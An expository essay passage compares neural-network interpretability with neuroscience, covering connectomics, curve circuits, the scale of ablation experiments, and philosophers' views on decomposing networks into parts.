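In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) count the effort to map all the connections in a brain as a disappointment, because circuits seldom match functions one to one and researchers relied on assumptions they had not examined. Olah points out that a map of which neurons connect doesn't show how strong the connections are, or whether they excite or inhibit.

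Artificial networks help decide between these explanations because researchers know all the weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but that the trained network has millions of weights and is far harder to understand. Missing data was therefore not the only problem.

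Full access can be enough to explain a small circuit, however. Kästner and Crook describe work by Olah and colleagues, who worked out how a circuit with about 50,000 parameters detects curves in InceptionV1. One of the researchers then used their explanation to set the weights of a new circuit by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Neuroscientists have no comparable way to check an explanation of a cortical area.

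For larger systems, the number of possible experiments is a problem even if each one is easy. The Transmitter's *Trading places* explains that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. GPT-2 Medium has only 384 attention heads, but researchers could ablate more than 10¹¹⁵ subsets of them. Interventions can also lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network, and researchers can sometimes change a behaviour by editing weights outside the part that seemed responsible for it. Better instruments would not remove these difficulties in brains either.

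Early neuroscientists focused on single cells because those were what they could record, and turned to populations when they could record many cells at once. Interpretability researchers could record every neuron from the start, but as Hu and colleagues describe, they also began with single units and later moved to patterns across many. This suggests that single neurons proved insufficient for reasons beyond limited instruments. But the two histories are not independent, because many interpretability researchers knew the neuroscience.

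### What philosophers recommend borrowing

The philosophers Kästner and Crook think researchers should study complex AI systems much as biologists study organisms. That means breaking a behaviour down into simpler functions, looking for the parts that perform them, and testing the results by intervening. Critics object that neuroscientists still don't understand the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that networks are easier to study because researchers know how they were built and trained, can do almost any experiment on them, and can design future ones to be easier to interpret.

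They also consider the objection that networks are too distributed to break down into parts. They think decomposability is a matter of degree that only research can settle, and that the parts needn't be neurons or layers. They stress that the similarity to biology lies in research strategy, not in particular methods. Most of the differences discussed here therefore don't undermine their proposal, since proposing and testing parts doesn't require an artificial neuron to resemble a cell. For the same reason, the similarity doesn't support specific conclusions, such as the idea that a shared part has one working.

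Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one, and the most useful level depends on what they want to explain. By this reasoning, the right counterpart of a cortical region could be an attention head for one question and a set of directions for another. Researchers can still choose the wrong parts for a given purpose. If two descriptions predict different effects from the same ablation, at least one of them is unreliable for predicting what ablations do.

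Vilas and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer. They say that the two fields differ in principle only in implementation, meaning the physical or virtual parts that carry out a computation. But reuse, degeneracy and polysemanticity all concern implementation, the level at which Vilas and colleagues expect brains and networks to differ. They also acknowledge that biological ideas about evolution and learning cannot easily be extended to artificial systems.

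The Transmitter article adds that neuroscience's tools can fail even on modestly complex circuits, so they may produce the same kinds of errors when applied to transformers. Vilas and colleagues suggest first testing a method on a system whose design is known, to see whether it would expose a false explanation. Small transformers trained to add and subtract would be good candidates, because researchers have worked out much of how they carry and borrow.
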